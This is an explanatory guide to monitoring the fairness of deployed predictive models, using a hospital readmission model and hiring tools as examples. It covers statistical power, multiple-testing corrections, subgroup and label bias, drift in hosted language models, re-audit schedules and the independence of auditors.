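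n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.70 × 0.30)) / (0.80 − 0.70)]² = 109

Group B has 30 returning patients a month, so collecting 109 cases takes nearly four months. A quarterly review has only 90. With 90 cases, the test signals a decline if the model flagged 65 or fewer, and its power is about 74%. About one quarterly review in four would therefore show no significant change even if the model were missing 30% of group B's returning patients instead of 20%.

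Even this is optimistic because it treats the launch value as exact. The hospital measured group B's launch sensitivity on 180 patients, and allowing for the uncertainty in that measurement reduces the power to about 60%. The 64 flagged patients in the table above are few enough to suggest that sensitivity has fallen from 0.80, but the floor test requires 60 or fewer.

Statistical tests are of little use for much smaller groups. A group with three returning patients a month would need three years to reach 109. Reviewers can instead have a doctor read the record of every patient in the group whom the model missed. After four or five records, the doctor may notice a pattern that a significance test could not find, such as all the patients having had their blood tests at an outside clinic whose results never reach the model.

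### Many tests at once

The hospital checks six groups: A, B, women, men, patients under 65 and patients of 65 or over. With four measures for each group, every meeting sees 24 tests. If the tests were independent and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71

The hospital's tests overlap because most patients in group A are also counted in another group, so the true chance of a false alarm is somewhat lower. But a committee that gets a false alarm at most meetings will soon stop believing any alarm.

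Dividing the 5% by 24, as the Bonferroni correction does, solves this but lowers the power to detect group B's decline in one quarter from 74% to about 33%. Reaching 80% would take about 235 cases, or almost eight months. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected proportion of false alarms among all alarms. The analyst sorts the 24 probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/24, the next with 0.05 × 2/24, and so on. The largest probability within its limit counts as an alarm, as do all smaller ones.

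Suppose the four smallest probabilities are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03. Their limits are 0.0021, 0.0042, 0.0063 and 0.0083, so three alarms remain after the correction. Only one would remain under Bonferroni, and at least four would remain with no correction.

The simplest remedy is to run fewer tests. If the hospital formally tests only sensitivity, the number of tests drops from 24 to six and the chance of a false alarm falls to 26%, again assuming the tests are independent. The hospital still reports specificity and calibration but does not test them. For a system whose failures can injure people, the hospital might reasonably leave the six tests uncorrected and accept an unnecessary investigation about once a year.

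Combining two quarters gives the test 180 cases and raises its power to detect group B's decline to 93%, provided the decline affected both quarters. If the decline began at the start of the second quarter, the earlier good results dilute it, and the power is only about 51%, lower than with the latest quarter alone. The review should check the latest quarter for sudden changes and a longer period for slow ones, and count these as separate tests.

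A small group's estimate can also borrow strength from the other groups. Statisticians do this with hierarchical models, which assume that the groups differ but not without limit. In the simplest version, the estimate is a weighted average of the group's own reading and the overall value. The weight on the group's own reading depends on how much groups really vary and how uncertain the reading is:

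weight = variance between groups / (variance between groups + sampling variance)

Suppose the model flags 63 of group B's 90 returning patients, a sensitivity of 0.70, while the overall value is 0.80. If true sensitivities typically differ between groups by about 0.03, the weight is:

0.03² / (0.03² + 0.70 × 0.30 / 90) = 0.28

and the estimate is:

0.28 × 0.70 + 0.72 × 0.80 = 0.77

After a full year at the same rate, with 360 cases, the weight would be 0.61 and the estimate 0.74.

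These estimates are more accurate on average than raw readings, and they keep a committee from reacting to a tiny group whose result was poor by chance. But they are risky as the only figure in a fairness review. If the model really has failed group B and no other group, the adjustment will keep group B's figure above the floor for months. The hospital should show the raw count beside the adjusted figure and apply the floor to the raw one.

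### Combined groups and separate jobs

A model can treat women and men equally, and groups A and B equally, while failing women in group B. Here is one possible quarter:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 210 / 255 = 0.82 | 198 / 255 = 0.78 | 408 / 510 = 0.80 |
| Group B | 30 / 45 = 0.67 | 42 / 45 = 0.93 | 72 / 90 = 0.80 |
| All | 240 / 300 = 0.80 | 240 / 300 = 0.80 | 480 / 600 = 0.80 |

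Every total is exactly 0.80, but the model misses a third of the women in group B. The hospital can find this only by looking at sex and group together.

Reviewers cannot check every combination of ethnicity, sex and age. Six ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 48 combinations, so with 200 returning patients a month, the average combination would have about four. Reviewers should choose a few combinations in advance, based on, for example, earlier complaints or known differences in care. About 15 women in group B return each month, so collecting the 109 cases needed for a formal test would take more than seven months. Reviewers can search the other combinations once a year and test anything they find on new data.

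In hiring, the equivalent problem is averaging across jobs. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied nearly 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games that the company pymetrics used to measure traits such as planning ability and risk-taking. For each position, a model compared each applicant's play with that of current employees and either recommended the applicant or did not. The Stanford-led researchers used the company's data but kept control of the analysis.

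Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is:

52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90

This is comfortably above 0.8, the level below which US regulators may suspect discrimination. The company's own researchers had earlier reported similar results.

Bommasani and colleagues got different results when they examined each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. Because some of these positions were popular, they received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended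 both groups at the most favoured group's rate in those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham (2026) that the average looks balanced if a model selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Grouping similar jobs together also hid most of the problem. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group whose overall ratios fell below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

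Correcting for multiple tests lowered the share of positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%, and on Hispanic applicants from 6.1% to 0.8%. Bommasani and colleagues report both versions because a regulator choosing which employers to investigate might find the uncorrected figures just as relevant.

These results, from one vendor and an unusual kind of test, may not apply to software that reads résumés. The researchers also could not check whether the models picked good employees, or whether an equally useful model with less adverse impact existed. Adverse impact can start an investigation under US law, but it does not prove a violation. Still, the finding about averages is solid and doesn't depend on the type of test. An employer's fairness review should calculate impact ratios for each job, and a hospital's should separate surgical from medical wards if the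 model might behave differently between them.

Some harms are invisible to any single employer. Among people who applied to ten positions, pymetrics models rejected 4% from all ten, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent. Only the vendor, or a regulator with access to its data, could discover this.

### When group data are missing

These calculations cannot include people whose group is unrecorded. In the hiring study, only 40.2% of applicants had reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues used only these self-reports and excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so they expect they undercounted the affected people and positions.

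Self-report is usually the most accurate source, but some patients don't answer. If only 40% of group B's patients state their ethnicity, the hospital can identify 12 of the group's 30 monthly cases, and collecting 109 takes about nine months. The patients who answer may also differ from those who don't. The hospital can partly check this by comparing the model's sensitivity in the two sets of patients, which doesn't require knowing anyone's ethnicity. If sensitivity is 0.80 among those who answered and 0.72 among those who didn't, the group figures probably leave out the patients for whom the model performs worst.

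The law restricts collecting and using data on people's group membership. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the use of data on ethnic origin or health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The AI Act has a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias, with strict safeguards. In the US, rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbid lenders from asking applicants about race, with exceptions such as home loans.

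Where people have not answered, analysts often infer a group from names and addresses. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B. The patient lives in an area where 30% of residents belong to it, compared with 15% nationally. If name and address are otherwise unrelated, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this patient belongs to group B:

(0.60 × 0.30 / 0.15) / (0.60 × 0.30 / 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.70 / 0.85) = 0.78

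The method is weaker for people who took a spouse's surname, and for members of a group who live mostly among other groups. Such errors tend to make gaps look smaller. Suppose the model's true sensitivity is 0.80 in group A and 0.70 in group B, and the method puts 90 returning patients in group B, of whom only 63 belong there. Their measured sensitivity is:

(63 × 0.70 + 27 × 0.80) / 90 = 0.73

The 27 patients whom the method wrongly put in group A lower that group's figure slightly, to 0.795, and the hospital would measure a gap of −0.065 instead of −0.10. The method could also overstate the gap if the misclassified patients differ from the rest of their true group. The hospital can use a sample of patients with known ethnicity to estimate how often the method is wrong and correct for it.

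The law on sensitive data still applies when a hospital infers a trait. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that information that reveals such a trait indirectly has the same protection as information that reveals it directly. There is also an ethical objection, since a patient who left the question blank may not want the hospital to guess. If the hospital infers traits at all, it should use the guesses only for group totals and never write them into a patient's record.

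A trusted third party, such as a statistics office, can hold the group data instead. The hospital sends it coded patient records with the model's flags and the outcomes. The third party links these to ethnicity and returns only counts for each group, so the hospital never learns any individual's ethnicity. Linking can introduce errors. When ProPublica matched COMPAS scores to court records by name and date of birth, a check of 400 cases found errors in 3.75%. Third parties may also withhold small counts to protect privacy, which could remove the combined groups the review is meant to examine. Replacing names with codes does not by itself exempt the records from data protection law, so the hospital still needs a legal basis for sending them and a contract that limits their use.

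The hospital should keep to whichever source it uses. If it switches from inference to self-report halfway through the year, the fairness gap may change suddenly even though the model hasn't.

### Watching a fairness gap between meetings

The hospital can put a fairness gap on a control chart. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tried this in eight evaluations, in areas such as criminal justice, lending, healthcare and education. Narla measured the gap by taking the share of each group that received a positive prediction and subtracting the lowest share from the highest. Narla first reduced the gap with software that sets a different threshold for each group, then simulated a steady return 60% of the way to its original value.

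The chart was a cumulative-sum chart, which added up the amount by which each reading exceeded 0.11 and sounded an alarm when the total passed 0.1. A reading of 0.13 would add only 0.02, so it would take six in a row to set off the alarm.

Narla tested 21 combinations of model and evaluation. In nine, the chart raised an alarm within two readings of release because the correction had never brought the difference down to an acceptable level. In five, the correction had worked, and the chart detected the simulated decline after seven or eight readings. The other seven never triggered an alarm, although one had drifted to about 0.13 by the end, too late for the total to grow large enough to trigger one.

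All five detections used the same data on law students, and Narla fixed the size of each decline in advance. The study therefore shows how such a chart behaves but gives little evidence of how often fairness drifts in practice. The early alarms may be its most useful result for a review, because anyone who checked only whether the correction had reduced the difference would have counted several of those nine models as successes.

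The study also shows how tiny groups can distort a measure that compares the best-treated group with the worst. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. With these groups included, the largest difference in error rates for one model was 1.000, the worst possible value. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced it to 0.296. The correction seemed to help in nine of the 14 cases with large initial differences, but Narla found that it helped in 13 once the tiny groups were left out.

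A system can also get worse while the gap between groups narrows. One lending model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. A fairness correction brought this ratio to 0.97, but only because the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4%. The actual default rate was 20%. Part of the increase in predicted defaults came from a change in how the software chose its thresholds rather than from the correction. Reviewers who saw only the ratio would have approved the change, so the hospital's papers show each group's counts as well as the gap between them.

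### When the label itself is wrong

Every measure based on outcomes depends on the outcome being the right one to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The algorithm predicted what each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

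According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients whose scores were at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra-care programme, and those from the 55th percentile up could qualify if their doctor agreed. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

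The kind of fairness review described so far could have missed this bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. An auditor who used cost as the label could have compared error rates by race every quarter and found nothing wrong. More cost data would not have helped, because the records were accurate. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with signs of uncontrolled illness.

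The hospital's model could have the same flaw. Suppose that each month 40 of group B's patients become ill enough to need readmission, but ten of them never come back because they cannot get transport or time off work. The hospital's records count those ten as well. The model learned from such records, so it flags only four of the ten, along with 24 of the 30 who do return. The review sees:

24 / 30 = 0.80

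The sensitivity for everyone who needed care is:

(24 + 4) / 40 = 0.70

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit should identify who chose the system's objective, which alternatives they considered and which proxies stand in for the real goal. This is sensible, but the written reasons for a proxy also need to be checked against data, because a committee can give good reasons for a bad one. Cost, for example, must once have seemed a reasonable proxy.

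Once a year, the hospital's group can compare patients from groups A and B who had the same risk score on a measure other than readmission, such as number of chronic conditions, later visits to a family doctor or deaths at home. If group B's patients are consistently sicker at the same score, the label probably misses some of their need. The analyst can then test other labels on a modest sample. In work on the cost algorithm's data, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions using 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. Changing the label means building a new model, which needs its own approval and new launch figures for every group.

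## How long an audit result stays valid

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor tested it. Anyone who relies on the report later assumes that nothing important has changed since. To limit reliance on that assumption, an organisation can have the result expire after a fixed interval. In New York, for example, a bias audit of a hiring tool is valid for a year. The organisation can also set re-audit triggers, such as a model update, that make the result expire.

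### What fixed intervals and triggers miss

Auditing at fixed intervals works even if nobody notices a change. But if audits are annual, a model that starts failing the day after one can run for a year before the next, while auditing a stable model takes up an auditor's time for little benefit. Audits triggered by specific events can bring a faster response, but somebody has to see the event and recognise its importance.

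| Re-audit after | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A set period | Slow changes with no clear starting date | Harm done before the next date |
| A model update | New versions that the provider announces | Unannounced changes, and many small updates that add up |
| A new population | A merger, or use on a new ward | A mix of patients that shifts a little every year |
| A changed threshold | A deliberate change in who gets flagged | Staff who start ignoring some of the flags |
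| An alarm from monitoring | Declines in the measures the hospital tracks | Declines in small groups, and harm that the labels do not record |
| A cluster of complaints | Problems nobody thought to measure | Harm to people who do not know a model was involved |

Auditing a system again after each dated model update can still miss changes in performance. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of one AI agent in commercial use, found that the agent's performance also changed between recorded releases. EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models call for a new report after a material change, but the provider largely decides what is material. As *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, a company could treat every small update as immaterial while the changes add up, as they did over the hospital's five small updates.

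Complaints are a weak trigger for re-auditing the hospital's readmission model. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may not report a problem if they don't know they can. A patient the model misses gets no phone call and has no reason to suspect anything went wrong.

Combining dates and triggers therefore makes sense. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, gives each piece of evidence a review date and a list of the parts of the system it depends on. The evidence is due for review on that date or when one of those parts changes, whichever comes first.

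### What to test again

A change need not invalidate the whole audit. The default rules in *R-BED* depend on the size of the change and on how closely the evidence depends on the part that changed:

| Size of change | Evidence depends heavily on the part | Evidence depends on it to some extent | Evidence barely depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A person confirms the evidence | Evidence stands | Evidence stands |
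| Minor change | Someone repeats the test | A person confirms the evidence | Evidence stands |
| Major change | Evidence no longer counts | Someone repeats the test | A person confirms the evidence |

Until a test is repeated, its old result cannot be used for new decisions and can support the existing approval only until a deadline. The framework does not model how patches accumulate, and recommends that each organisation set its own limit on them.

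Suppose the hospital raises its threshold from 10% to 12%. The predicted risks stay the same, so the calibration results still hold. An analyst can recalculate sensitivity and specificity for every group from stored scores and outcomes, perhaps in an afternoon. If the hospital starts using the model on a maternity ward, it has to collect outcomes for those patients first, which could take months.

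Experts disagree about how much of an audit to repeat when the model itself changes. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, calls for repeating every test done before the first deployment. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow, but need new evidence about the model's outputs. The two positions lead to similar work for the hospital. Testing a new version on stored records takes little effort, so the hospital should repeat all of those tests. Interviews about how nurses use the flags can wait if nothing about the calls has changed.

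### The same model a year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated a fairness audit over 13 months to see whether its results would last. Language models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic played an investor who reads a startup pitch, decides whether to invest and names a sum in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's gender, origin and university varied. There were two genders, six origins, three names for each combination of gender and origin, and six universities:

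2 × 6 × 3 × 6 = 216 founders

Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less prestigious universities in the same countries. Each model judged every founder 25 times, making 5,400 calls per run. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. Five weeks later, in October, he tested six models on six different pitches, bringing the total to 248,400 calls.

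By September 2026, Facchini could still use only one of the original four models under its old name, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Facchini sent it the same prompts as in 2025 and compared nine effects: one for an elite university, one for gender, five for origin and two for the university's country. A joint test of all nine showed that the pattern had changed (F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 200 comparisons.

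The effect of an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37, or from €16,950 to €12,966. The effect sizes are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. An advantage for founders with French names, which was 0.30 in 2025, disappeared. When Facchini tested the model again five weeks later, the elite effect was 0.38 and none of the nine effects had changed detectably.

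The evidence is weaker than the number of calls suggests, because the founders shared only 36 names. If a model favors one name, thousands of calls will repeat that preference without showing how the model treats other people from the same group. When every call is counted separately, the fall in the elite effect is statistically significant after correction for nine tests (p = 0.029). With the names as the unit of analysis, it is not significant (p = 0.585), and neither is the change in any other single effect. The conclusion therefore depends on the joint test, a kind of test that can produce false positives too often with so few names. The change also seems modest, since further tests ruled out a shift as large as 0.20 in five of the nine effects, including the elite effect.

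Facchini could not identify the cause. OpenAI may have changed how it ran the model or served a different model under the same name, and the 2025 records do not show which model produced the answers.

### Retired models and their successors

For the other three providers, Facchini compared the 2025 model with the successor offered a year later. Only the OpenAI pair was tested on the same day, so the other comparisons mix the effect of a new model with the effects of other changes over the year. Taken together, the nine effects differed between the old and new models in all four pairs. The table shows how much more the models invested on average in founders from elite universities, counting a refusal as zero.

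| Provider | Original model | Successor | Change significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | No |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | No |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | Yes |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | No |

DeepSeek's successor also favored elite founders in a different way. The old model funded them about 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and the new one 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, however, the gap in amounts shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who measured only those amounts would have reported a large improvement.

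Mistral's results could also mislead, because its elite effect rose from 0.23 to 0.51 on the standardised scale while the gap in euros shrank slightly. The new model's amounts varied much less, with a standard deviation of €39,000 instead of €106,000, so a similar gap looked larger. A re-audit should report the raw figures as well.

The elite effect was positive in all 16 runs with the original pitch. In the October test, it was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from one OpenAI model. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares the bias, probably because they learn from similar data, but that an audit result applies only to the model tested and the date of the test. If so, an audit result can go out of date even though the bias remains.

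Facchini developed the theory and three of the four hypotheses after collecting the data from both Septembers, so those data could not test them independently. The prediction that the elite effect would hold across pitches came before the October data. A preference for elite universities may also be unusually persistent. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on résumé screening and found that earlier models preferred White applicants, while models from 2024 onwards showed either no racial gap or a preference for Black applicants of up to three percentage points. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compared five generations of OpenAI models and found that bias often rebounded in later versions. Results from older models can suggest what to look for in a new one, but the new model still has to be tested.

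### Changed serving, replaced models and notice

Facchini distinguishes two ways a rented model can change. In "version drift", the provider serves the same model but changes the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. The faults that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 were version drift. In "product drift", the model's name leads to a different model or stops working. For example, since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

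Changes to how a model is served are harder for a customer to trace than a replacement, which usually has a published date. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that infrastructure changes a few times a year can alter a model's output, but Facchini found no dates that would explain the change in GPT-4.1. Even five weeks may be too long to assume stability. The elite effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 between September and October 2026, and this change remained after correction at the level of names. However, Facchini retested each model only once, so the rise could be ordinary variation between runs.

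Facchini also reviewed the public documents and contracts of the five providers and of Together AI, the company that hosted the DeepSeek models:

| Company | Stated notice before retiring a standard model | Notice for the models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Three months |
| Google | None stated | Three and a half months |
| Mistral | Six months | Three months |
| Together AI | Two to three weeks | A removal date only |
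| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still in service |

None of these periods covers a year. OpenAI and Mistral gave less notice than they had promised in their own policies, and no contract guaranteed a stable model. One person coded the documents with help from a language model. Large customers may have better private contracts.

Outsiders also have trouble checking which model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine providers, including the five in Facchini's study. All nine offered versioned model names, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it served was the one it had evaluated for safety. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a change in capability, behaviour or a component such as a safety filter should trigger disclosure or a new evaluation.

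Customers can at least detect many changes cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities of the possible first words or word fragments of the answer. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year. Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve their models. None of the changes was at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, so the models behind some names do seem to stay the same for months.

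Because many providers do not reveal these probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to give two different answers. Even a slight change in the model can then change which answer is more likely. This method detected lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One of them matched Together AI's announcement that it had redirected a model name to a different model. Neither method can show whether a change affected fairness, but the hospital could use one to decide when to rerun its fixed set of discharge letters.

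To address these problems, Facchini proposes that auditors test a provider's successive models rather than a single one, that every response identify the model that produced it, and that a retirement notice or redirect trigger a re-audit. Deployers would use fixed versions where they can and keep their exact prompts and scoring rules, so that they can tell a change in the model from a change in the test. Identifying the model in each response would reveal many replacements, but not changes in how a model is served. For instance, Claude's elite effect rose while the model name in its responses stayed the same.

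### The cost of waiting

The hospital can estimate what a long interval costs in patients. If sensitivity for group B's 30 monthly cases falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the model misses three more patients each month:

30 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 3

A fall is equally likely at any point between two yearly audits, so on average it goes unexamined for six months. The auditor then waits a month for the last labels and takes two months to report:

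3 × (6 + 1 + 2) = 27 patients

With a quarterly review, the average wait is a month and a half, followed by a month for labels and half a month to prepare and hold the meeting:

3 × (1.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 9 patients

These are averages. If the fall comes just after a check, the totals are 45 and about 14.

Both calculations assume that the first check detects the fall. A quarterly review can miss it because group B is small, and each miss leaves nine more patients without a call. A yearly audit has more cases, but it may average those from before and after the fall. If the fall comes halfway through the year, group B's average for the year is 0.75, and a formal test against the launch value would miss the change about one time in four. Another 36 patients would then go without a call before the next audit. The auditor can reduce this risk by examining each quarter separately.

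Six of the 27 patients are missed while the auditor prepares the report, so the contract should require the auditor to notify the hospital of any apparent breach immediately. Auditing every six months would lower the total to 18, but the hospital would have to pay for twice as many audits.

Triggers can work even better when the hospital controls the change. Before installing an update, staff can run it on the past year's discharges, which include 360 returning patients from group B. That is enough to detect a fall to 0.70 almost every time. The comparison is imperfect because calls prompted by the old version have already prevented some readmissions.

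### A calendar by level of risk

Practitioners have not agreed on how often to check a system. In workshops held by Rao and colleagues, participants asked how frequent checks should be and whether to schedule them by date, trigger them by events, or do both. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, found little mature evidence from systems in routine clinical use.

Published advice therefore relies mostly on judgement. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, a guide for smaller medical companies, suggests monthly or quarterly reviews, with automatic alerts in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the leading AI companies, recommends checking each element as often as it changes. Auditors would examine management practices once or twice a year, review model releases as they happen and monitor the behaviour of served models continuously. The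 paper also notes that there is no consensus on how large a change should require a new certification.

*R-BED* gives a schedule of checks for four levels of risk. At the highest level, staff check signals daily, review them weekly and retest safeguards monthly, and an approval lasts at most 90 days. At the lowest level, they check signals monthly and do the rest once a year. Nobody has tested whether this schedule prevents more harm than another would.

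The following calendar is a reasonable starting point for a hospital, employer or public agency:

| | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A sepsis alarm, or a model that can stop benefit payments | The readmission model, or a tool that ranks job applicants | A tool that sorts routine appointment requests |
| Monitoring | Daily | Weekly | Monthly |
| Fairness review | Monthly | Quarterly | Yearly |
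| Independent audit | Every six months | Yearly | Every two years |
| Planned change | Retest before use; the auditor checks major changes | Retest before use | Retest before use |
| Unannounced change or alarm | Start retesting the same day | Start within a week | Start within a month |

Meeting more often does not produce more data. With group B's 30 cases from a single month, a review would detect a fall to 0.70 less than half the time, so monthly reviews of a small group have to rely more on individual patients' records.

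An organisation can lengthen an interval after several stable years, as long as the triggers remain in place, and should shorten it after a breach. If it cannot afford all the checks, *R-BED* recommends keeping the system in its current category, rather than moving it to a lower one, and giving the governance committee a list of the unfunded checks.

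## Appointing an independent auditor and giving it enough access

On the calendar above, the hospital's readmission model gets an independent audit once a year. An auditor who hopes for more work from the hospital has a reason to be lenient, but one with no ties to it may never see its records. The hospital therefore has to give the auditor enough access without gaining too much control over the result.

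### Internal, contracted and outside auditors

Auditors are of three broad kinds, which people in the trade sometimes call first, second and third parties.

| Auditor | Example for the hospital | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The hospital's own audit department | Can see every record and knows the staff | Works for the organisation it is judging |
| Contracted | A firm that the hospital hires | Gets records under the contract | The hospital may pick a lenient firm or keep the report private |
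| Fully outside | A university, newsroom or regulator acting on its own | The hospital cannot stop it from publishing | Often gets no records unless a law or court compels the hospital |

An internal audit can find faults early and put the records in order for an outside auditor, but it is not an independent audit. Diakopoulos argues that its value for accountability depends on the power and independence of the internal unit. An audit department that answers to the hospital's board can criticise a model the medical director likes much more easily than the analysts who maintain that model can.

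Contracted auditors can see a great deal and still have no effect. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe three audits that their organisation, Eticas, carried out under contract in Latin America. Only one of the reports was published. One of the unpublished reports covered a model that scored 3.9 million children for a national child-welfare service. Eticas reported in March 2020 that the model in practice detected poverty. The findings became public only in 2026, and the country was not named.

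Outside auditors can struggle to get access to the system. Amnesty International tried to audit software that links people's records in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not get access to it and published its method and human rights findings instead. Campaigners in Buenos Aires got further by going to court. By law, the city's face-recognition system could be used only to search for people on a list of fugitives, but examiners appointed in the case found that users had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list.

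### What independence requires

The people responsible for the model must not select its auditor. In the hospital, the deputy medical director owns the model, so the board's audit committee should choose. If several firms are qualified, the committee can draw one at random so that nobody can pick the most lenient one.

The auditor's fee should be fixed before the work starts, be high enough to cover the work, and not depend on the result. Ideally, someone other than the hospital would pay it, such as a regulator or a fund to which many hospitals contribute. Rules like New York's bar auditors with a financial interest in the client, but still let the client choose which auditor to pay.

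The hospital needs some say over the report, because an auditor can get facts wrong or reveal a patient's identity. But if the hospital can change the conclusions or delay publication indefinitely, readers have little reason to trust the report. The contract should let the hospital point out errors by a set date and let the auditor decide what to change.

An auditor's other business with the client can threaten its independence more than the audit fee does. A firm that earns $40,000 for the audit and $400,000 a year for maintaining the hospital's computers would risk ten times its fee by writing a harsh report. Owning shares in the client or hoping for a job there creates the same conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the condition that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

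### A trial of auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from pollution audits of factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different system. The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years and left the others under the old ones.

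The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges revisited the plants to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Half of these unannounced "backchecks" took place within about ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more.

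The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. The average fee stayed the same:

0.25 × 35,000 + 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.50 × 52,500 = 45,000

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and were unlikely to interest the regulator. The new rules cut false reports of this kind by 23 percentage points, or about 80%:

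29 − 23 = 6%

Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

The old system had reasonable safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

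In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the two sets, so the new rules did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

Every plant under the new rules got all four parts, so the trial cannot show which of them caused the results. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with backchecks. They also found some evidence, though not from the randomisation, that paying auditors for accuracy helped in its own right.

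### How far the trial applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. But the conflict of interest is the same for AI, since a client that chooses and pays its auditor can reward leniency whatever the auditor is measuring. AI auditors would probably be affected too, though it is much less certain how large the effect would be or whether the same remedy would work.

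A factory's emissions have a legal limit and a standard way of measuring them, but an auditor has to judge whether a fairness gap is acceptable. A second team can recalculate the hospital model's sensitivity, just as it can repeat a pollution reading, but it cannot check that judgment in the same way. Linking auditors' pay to backchecks might even encourage them to stick to whatever is easy to recalculate.

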